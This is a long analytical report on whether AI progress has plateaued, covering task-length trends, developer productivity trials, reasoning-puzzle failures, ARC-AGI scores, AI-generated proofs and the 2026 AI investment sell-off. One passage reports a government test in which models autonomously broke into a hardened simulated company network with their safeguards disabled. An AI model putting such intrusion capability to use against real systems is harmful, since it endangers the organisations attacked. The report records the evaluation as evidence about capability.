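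When the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, even a small improvement in it greatly increases the length of task at which models reach a given success rate. This explains how that length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates, while the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

The difference is clearer in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. In the MIT data, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.27, so a doubling lowers them by about 0.08. On METR's tasks, where the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a doubling lowers them by about 0.6. The last row below shows what the two doubling times mean for a task on which a model now succeeds half the time.

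| | METR's software tasks | MIT study's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the horizon to double | About 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Fall in log-odds when a task is twice as long | About 0.6 | About 0.08 |
| Success a year later, starting from 50% | About 86% | About 59% |

The success rate on the work tasks, the measure an employer would notice, improved much more slowly. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to more than 70%. If the failure rate starts at 30% and halves every two and a half years, it falls to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in the second half of 2030. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 at the minimum standard. They call this an upper bound because it assumes the recent pace continues.

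The study gives skeptics reason to expect gradual change in most offices, but it contains no evidence of a plateau. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every length. The data also end within weeks of GPT-5's release, so they don't cover what has happened since.

Part of the flatness may come from the ratings. Reviewers differ in how strict they are, and their estimates of how long a task takes are rough. Random errors in either would make the curve of success against task length look flatter than it is. GPT-4 had also already selected the tasks as suitable, and reviewers rated the answers on behalf of an imaginary manager, whose approval is easier to earn than a real manager's.

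OpenAI's GDPval, another test of office work, also shows modest performance but quick improvement. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human experts on just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in that score. Performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models. They also caution that the common claim that AI does such tasks about a hundred times more cheaply leaves out the cost of specifying the work, checking it and integrating it with other work.

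### Work that needs judgment

Some work has no right answer to check against. In November, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks of this kind that matter for AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's account of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

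Failures like these could limit how much AI speeds up research even if it writes all the code, because a fast and accurate answer to a poor question is of little use. Reinforcement learning also helps less with choosing research questions, since people may need months to find out whether a research direction was good.

Still, the models had improved. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, so the bar was presumably lower than usefulness. The two grades are evidence against the idea that judgment has stopped improving altogether, but they reveal little about the pace, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not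 surprised that models fell short on them.

### Programmers with and without AI

For a while, the best-known evidence that benchmark gains did not carry over came from METR itself. Between February and June 2025, it randomly chose which tasks a group of experienced open-source developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial ended before GPT-5 came out, so it tested an earlier generation of tools.

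METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

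METR does not trust these results, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, so the trial did not count those savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

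The true benefit was therefore probably larger than METR measured, but the trial can't show how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. These differences go in the direction METR's explanation predicts, but they don't measure the benefit on tasks that developers never submitted.

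In the fall of 2026, METR piloted another design, in which everyone works on the same task, so nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

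The pilot compared two models with each other, so its result can't be combined with the 19% slowdown to calculate the total benefit of AI. But it is more useful for judging whether progress has plateaued. People doing a research task worked nearly twice as fast with the better model, which is hard to explain if gains since early 2026 exist only on benchmarks. However, the pilot covered only one task, and that task was unusually easy to score because anyone can measure how long a script takes to run.

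### More code and faster progress

In September 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. OpenAI largely conceded this in its first report that month. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because the work AI automates least will take up more of researchers' effort and become the new bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Computing power, another limit on research, had also grown, so the agents can't explain all of the increase in experiments.

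Simple arithmetic supports Narayanan. If a project takes ten days, five of them spent coding, and agents make the coding eight times as fast, the project will take about 5.6 days. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five days, so faster coding can at most halve the total time.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR accepts that this does not mean eight times as much research (Kwa 2026). But if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

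The gain can exceed the limit in the ten-day example because researchers who can produce code more easily can choose projects that need more of it. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times the output. If code has a weight of only one third, the same increase in code doubles output.

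The weak point in Kwa's argument is his assumption about quality, because agents may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

More output per researcher would also speed up progress, but by much less than the increase in output. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, 2.8 times the labor makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress and the other half keeps its old pace, eight times the code would then make overall progress about 1.35 times as fast.

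METR's assessment of Anthropic addresses Narayanan's argument more directly, because it starts from the capability of the finished models. Its estimate is that the pace doubled, which is more than the 1.35 times in this example. AI may be helping with much more than code, or something other than AI may explain part of the difference.

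## Do missing breakthroughs and persistent failures show a ceiling?

A skeptic can accept that models have kept improving since GPT-5 and still believe that current methods are close to their limit. One possible sign of a limit is that new models often arrive without a breakthrough. Another is that even the best models fail at tasks that look easy.

The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence of a ceiling, because steady progress in small steps also produces unexciting releases. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, a company that releases a model every three months gains 3.5 points each time, while one that waits two years gains 28. Only the second company's release will look like a breakthrough, even though both companies improve at the same rate.

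Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far such a release should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives a nearby ceiling a 20% chance. They expect a disappointing release with 90% probability if the ceiling exists and 60% if it doesn't. After one disappointing release, the probability of a ceiling is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

So the release should raise their estimate from 20% to 27%. If releases are so frequent that 85% of them would disappoint even without a ceiling, the estimate rises only to 21%. An impressive release is more informative. With the original figures, it has a 10% chance if there is a ceiling and a 40% chance if there isn't, so it would cut the estimate from 20% to 6%.

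Three disappointments in a row would raise the estimate to 46% only if they were independent, and they seldom are. For example, the chip shortage that kept OpenAI from building a giant GPT-5 could also hold back its next model, whether or not a ceiling exists.

These probabilities are invented, but anyone who draws a much stronger conclusion from one release has to explain why that release would have been surprising if there were no ceiling. That is hard to do for GPT-5, which came out less than four months after o3.

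### A steady trend can hide a ceiling

It is equally unsafe to conclude from a steady trend that there is no ceiling. Growth towards a limit often follows a logistic curve,

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the limit, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half its limit. Well before t₀, the curve almost coincides with the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives 1 − L/K, so the percentage by which the logistic has fallen behind always equals the percentage of the limit it has reached. At a tenth of its limit, it is only 10% below the exponential.

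The table shows a quantity that doubles every four months at first.

| Share of the limit reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time at that point | Months since the 10% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 13 |
| 75% | 75% | 16 months | 19 |

Nobody could detect a 10% gap in today's time horizons, since METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 spans a factor of four. Yet 13 months later this curve would be at half its limit, with only one doubling left. A good record up to December 2026 is therefore compatible with a ceiling that becomes obvious in 2028. Such a record also doesn't help locate the ceiling, as the failure of Ge and colleagues' single S-curve illustrates.

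The growth rate of AI capability is a better warning sign than its level, because judging by the level requires guessing where the exponential trend would have been by now. Measuring the growth rate well would require frequent tests of many models on many long tasks. Returns on investment could reveal a slowdown even sooner. If companies had to increase compute and research faster and faster to keep the doubling time constant, the trend would look healthy even though the methods behind it were yielding less for the same investment.

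Another warning sign would be a group of tasks that several generations of models almost always fail, even as average success across all tasks rises. Persistent failures therefore deserve more attention than disappointing releases.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple reported the best-known failures in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

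Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while reasoning helped on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no difference. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

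Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the study as a more thorough version of the trick questions people use to expose language models. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found that the study had counted models as failing river puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped those cases but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

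Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. He believed that models failed in the original test because they cut long answers short. But by his own estimate, they had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, and most collapsed before nine. In Apple's data, the first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, which stopping early wouldn't explain.

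Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) separated the two puzzles more carefully in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, it still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole problem. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

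### Why small errors look like a collapse

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer, even if it is equally good at every move. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing T moves is p^T. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model solves the five-disk version 86% of the time, the seven-disk version 53%, the eight-disk version 28% and the ten-disk version less than 1%.

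*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by removing the need for a plan. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then told them which words to look up and add to a running total. Errors still accumulated. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, a good open model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but recent reasoning models did not. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

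The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate.

Independent errors are too simple a model, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that they fit the data poorly. In their account, small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In the simplest case of their formula,

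accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The full formula has a second parameter, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted most of the results from eight kinds of task and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.

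This explains why the algorithm didn't help the models Apple tested, since they had probably already learned it and failed to carry it out. It doesn't explain the river puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river puzzle that takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had few examples to learn from. Depending on such examples would be a real weakness in reasoning, though newer models have partly overcome it.

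*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro performed well on river-crossing puzzles where the other four often collapsed. GPT-5 Pro also solved logic problems through the sixth level of difficulty, while most models were failing by the third. But average performance fell sharply after the third level, and almost no model solved a Sudoku.

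Utsho and colleagues take sudden failure as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually. But the formula in their own paper, p^T, produces a steep fall with no change in how the model works. Some failures may also come from formatting, since they counted any deviation from the required format as wrong. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, a year before today's best.

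A group led by Cognizant AI Lab avoided the collapse by changing the system around the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. Each call to a small model produced a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, k. If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the vote picks the right move with probability

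p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each call picks the right move 99% of the time and a move needs a four-vote lead to be chosen, a wrong move wins the vote about once in 96 million times, which gives a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. With only one call per move, the attempt would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves.

The researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, and voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. Even so, the point where a single unaided model collapses is not a ceiling on what people can build with it.

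### A "brittle mirage"

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the more general argument that a model's written reasoning reproduces patterns from its training data and breaks down when a problem differs from them. Nobody outside the companies knows what frontier models were trained on, so the team at Arizona State University trained its own models from scratch in a small artificial environment.

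The "texts" in this world were short strings of letters. One of the two main operations replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE became NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, so APPLE became PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the steps.

The models were right 100% of the time on familiar combinations of operations. In a harder test, they had seen both operations during training but never the second one applied twice in a row, and they got only 0.01% of the problems right. When an operation was entirely new, they got none right. But they quickly learned the missing kind of problem once it was added to the training data, at a rate of only about 15 examples in 100,000.

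The result for entirely new operations isn't surprising, because a learner that has never seen an operation can't know what its symbol means. The 0.01% is more troubling, because a person who understood both operations could easily apply one of them twice.

The models' small size is only a partial reply. The models trained from scratch had at most 3 billion parameters, but the team also fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion and reports the same general pattern. A better reply is that these models were trained on only a few combinations of operations, so training put little pressure on them to learn how operations combine in general. A frontier model is trained on an enormous variety of combinations.

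Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that the average error on new problems is at most the training error, plus 2B·Δ, plus a term that shrinks with more data. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how far the new problems differ from the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the error on unfamiliar problems will be high. When Δ is above 0.5, the bound is higher than B, so it doesn't limit the error at all.

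The experiment is good evidence that a model can write fluent reasoning steps and still give a wrong answer, and that small models can fail to combine things they know. It can't establish where frontier models stop generalizing. Nobody can calculate Δ for a closed model, so whenever one succeeds, a defender of the theory can say the problem must have resembled the training data.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was a stronger challenge to frontier models because it tested them directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as object, number and shape. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers made the tasks more complex than in the first version and evened out their difficulty.

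Early scores were close to zero. GPT-4.5 got less than 1% and o3 about 4%, while ordinary people solved around half of the puzzles they tried. Skeptics reasonably asked why systems that did well in mathematics competitions couldn't learn a simple new rule.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, reports that the best team in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* estimates the average human score at 53% or lower and reports that GPT-5.2 had scored above that. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

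A high score could partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* also warns that the puzzles used for its public ranking carry some risk because they have passed through companies' commercial systems. The sequel, ARC-AGI-3, is a useful check on both worries. Released in March 2026, it consists of 135 small games whose rules the player must discover by playing. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that spring, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which had both done well on other benchmarks.

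By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran in software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, so the result reflects both the model and that software.

The skeptics were right that success on one reasoning test does not necessarily carry over to the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Any skeptics who took a near-zero score as a sign of a limit, however, were wrong. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in mid-October, so the best models' scores stayed near zero for about seven months at most.

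In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) propose as a general rule that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date. They cite several tests that researchers reran. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17% to 64% in 16 months.

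The rule is sensible, but the examples may make progress look more universal than it is, because researchers have more reason to repeat a test when they expect a better score. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for several of the tests they reviewed, and they concede that the trend could stop. A failure becomes evidence of a limit if it persists through several generations of models, more compute and different tools, but none of these three has done so.

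### What models did in 2026

Some results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP, a large class of problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

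On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the model proved its main result in Lean.

The third result is in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

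These results refute the idea that models can only repeat or lightly rearrange known solutions, unless "rearrange" includes much of what mathematicians do. They also refute the idea that long chains of reasoning must collapse. A single bad step can ruin a long proof, just as it can ruin a Tower of Hanoi solution, but a model can check its work in Lean and fix the bad step before going on.

The results don't show that models are reliable, and there could still be a ceiling at a higher level. A model can fail at a proof a thousand times and still succeed, because it needs only one correct proof and a computer can check it, but someone who handles a customer's accounts needs to be right nearly every time. In the hacking test, the network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Success is also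 easier to recognize in mathematics and hacking than in work that needs judgment, where METR still finds models weak.

### Is a new idea still needed?

In late 2025, two co-founders of OpenAI argued that current models lacked something basic. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that models generalize far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a worse career than a student who practices for 100 hours and does well. He thought today's models are even more extreme than the first student. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

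Many listeners took the interview as a prediction of a plateau. Days later, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important will continue to be missing." In this report's terms, he expects a ceiling on one ability but no general plateau.

Andrej Karpathy had told Patel in October that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work like an employee or an intern. He said they lacked continual learning, among other things, so a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it. By February 2026 he was much more positive about coding agents. He wrote on X that they basically hadn't worked before December and had basically worked since, and he credited better quality, coherence and persistence.

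So agents became useful to him in one field without the missing ability. That weakens the claim that progress has to wait for a new idea, but it doesn't show that models could learn on the job. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. It can use the information it is given and write notes to read later, but its experience with one customer doesn't change its weights unless the developer trains it again.

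That kind of experience helps people a lot. METR found that outside contractors took far longer than the code's maintainers to solve the same problems. If notes and long memories can't replace that experience, models may remain like brilliant contractors on their first day, and they will be unable to do many jobs even if they reach the top score on every benchmark.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some reason to doubt that this is a hard limit, since the best models now discover the rules of an unfamiliar game faster than most people. But a game is short, and everything the player learns fits into a single session, so the results don't show whether a model would be better at a job in its sixth month than in its first.

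Researchers may also find a new idea. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that AGI still needed new ideas, but it also described reasoning systems, then about a year old, as an invention on a par with language models. Past breakthroughs don't guarantee another, but they make it important for anyone who predicts a ceiling to say in advance which methods count as current. Otherwise, they could call any advance past the ceiling a new idea.

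The claim about learning on the job is easier to test. An employer could give one model the same job for six months, let it keep all its notes, and compare its work each month with that of an identical model starting fresh. If the experienced model pulled ahead as quickly as a new employee improves, it would have the ability that is said to be missing. If it did no better than the fresh model, and this held for several generations of models, that would be evidence for Sutskever's argument of a persistent failure, which the puzzles did not provide.

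## Would a fall in AI investment mean that progress is over?

Two AI booms have ended in deep funding cuts, followed by lean years known as AI winters. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) describes the loop behind them. Promises attract money, the money pays for advances, and the advances encourage bigger promises, until customers discover what the technology can't do. Funders then cut their budgets, researchers achieve less, and the lack of results seems to justify the cuts.

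The first AI winter began in the early 1970s. Machine translation had proved far beyond the computers of the time, and American and British funders withdrew. In the early 1980s, companies began selling expert systems, programs meant to imitate a specialist's judgment, along with expensive computers designed to run them. At a 1984 conference, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that unrestrained hype would bring another winter, and within three years the industry had collapsed. The programs failed in unfamiliar situations, and ordinary workstations could do the same work as the special computers for a fraction of the price.

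Both winters slowed research, and the methods of each period had real limits. But the field later recovered with other methods, so neither winter is evidence of a limit on AI as a whole. The second winter was also partly a commercial failure, in which the makers of specialized computers lost their customers to cheaper machines.

In November 2024, just after the reports about Orion, Sparks thought a third AI winter was possible unless developers fundamentally changed how neural networks work. He also thought this boom differed from the earlier ones because this generation of AI had produced something people could use, and its sales since then support that view.

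### A fifty-billion-dollar market

In August 2025, Newport asked skeptics how large the economic impact of generative AI would be. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, replied, "This is a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market." Gary Marcus said fifty billion, "maybe a hundred." Because neither gave a date more specific than the coming years, sales in 2026 can show that their forecasts were too low but can't confirm them.

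OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That figure had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's target. Anthropic's latest figure is higher, at about $81 billion a year as of October 31, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

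| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (October 31) |
| Recorded revenue, July–September | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Sales through cloud providers | Records only its own share of some sales | Records the full price |

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales differently. When a cloud provider sells $100 worth of Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI records only its share of certain sales. If the provider kept $20, OpenAI would report $80 in revenue and Anthropic would report $100, though both would earn the same profit. In September, news outlets reported OpenAI's revenue as $70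 billion a year, a figure adjusted to match Anthropic's method.

Annualized revenue can also overstate a company's yearly revenue. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. An extra $1 billion in usage fees during those 28 days therefore adds $13 billion to the total.

Recorded revenue is a stricter test. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Adding Anthropic's quarterly $17 billion gives a combined rate of about $108 billion a year. If OpenAI's method of counting revenue reduced Anthropic's figure by two sevenths, as it reduced OpenAI's own from $70 billion to $50 billion, the total would be about $88 billion.

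Zitron's forecast was too low by any of these counts. Marcus's upper figure holds only under the strictest count, which leaves out every other company that sells AI.

Zitron could answer that the companies sell below cost and the market would be smaller if customers paid the full price. That may be true of OpenAI, whose operating loss last quarter was larger than its revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The Next Web puts the adjusted loss at $10.9 billion. But Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and came close to breaking even in the third.

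Zitron's other argument has held up better. AI revenue can far exceed a skeptic's forecast and still be too small to repay the investment. Zitron calculated that the seven largest US technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 18 months and earned only about $35 billion from AI. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), Stanford's AI100 report still found in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way," with no economic impact visible in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

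### Why AI shares fell in the fall of 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6. Two days later, AI shares fell on the news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, not $70 billion, as Wheatley reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). The lower figure came from a difference in how OpenAI counted customers' payments, not from a loss of customers.

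Share prices fell again at the end of the month. Lang and Uberti (2026) report in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13% in a day after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because of queries in Google's own AI mode. Amazon reported a steep fall in free cash flow, the money left after investment. Intel's shares fell 29% when it predicted a long slump in sales of personal computers, which the AI boom had made more expensive by driving up the price of memory chips.

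On November 5, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Voters had just rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Investors also worried about returns on AI spending and about the debts of smaller data center companies, which higher interest rates had made harder to finance.

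An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Nobody quoted in this coverage said that models had stopped improving. The closest to a complaint about capability came in December, when reports partly blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But one of the testers Forlini cites was comparing it with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which he preferred for coding. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network. A company can improve its model and still lose sales if a competitor's model is better.

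Some investors were still putting money into AI during the sell-off. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

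### A share price measures expected profit

The value of a company depends on the profits that investors expect it to pay them, discounted because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. If those payments start at D in a year and then grow forever at a rate g, and investors require a return of r, the company is worth

V = D / (r − g)

A company that will pay out $10 billion next year, with payments growing 5% a year, is worth $250 billion if investors require a return of 9%. If interest rates rise and investors require 10%, it is worth $200 billion, a fifth less, even though nothing about its technology or its customers has changed.

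Competition can also reduce an AI company's profit without making its existing models worse. Suppose a company has sales of $100 billion and costs of $80 billion, and a rival forces it to cut prices by 10%. If it sells the same amount as before, its profit halves from $20 billion to $10 billion, while its customers get the same models for less money. More expensive electricity or a delayed data center would also reduce profit without affecting the quality of existing models.

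Share prices contain some information about capability, since investors would expect lower profits if new models stopped being more useful. But to use a fall as evidence of a plateau, one would have to rule out interest rates, competition, costs and politics, all of which were at work in the fall of 2026. Shares in Alphabet and Intel fell partly because people were using so much AI.

### How less money would slow progress

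A long fall in investment would eventually affect the models, as developers rented or built fewer data centers, trained smaller models than planned and ran fewer experiments. Smaller data center companies are the most vulnerable, because they borrow heavily to build capacity that others use. By November 5, shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had each lost at least half their value in a month. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave was at a record high.

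A fall in investment would mostly affect AI progress after a delay, because data centers take time to build. UBS analysts told investors that possible pauses in construction put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028, and models trained in those data centers would come out later still. Most models in 2027 will therefore run on equipment ordered before the sell-off. Progress could slow sooner if companies short of cash move chips from research to paying customers, which they can do within days.

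Even analysts who have become more pessimistic do not yet expect spending to fall. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expects growth in spending to peak in 2027 rather than in 2028 or 2029, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). He still expects the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States will never open. Some may open elsewhere, since Meta's president said that every large cloud company was considering building abroad.

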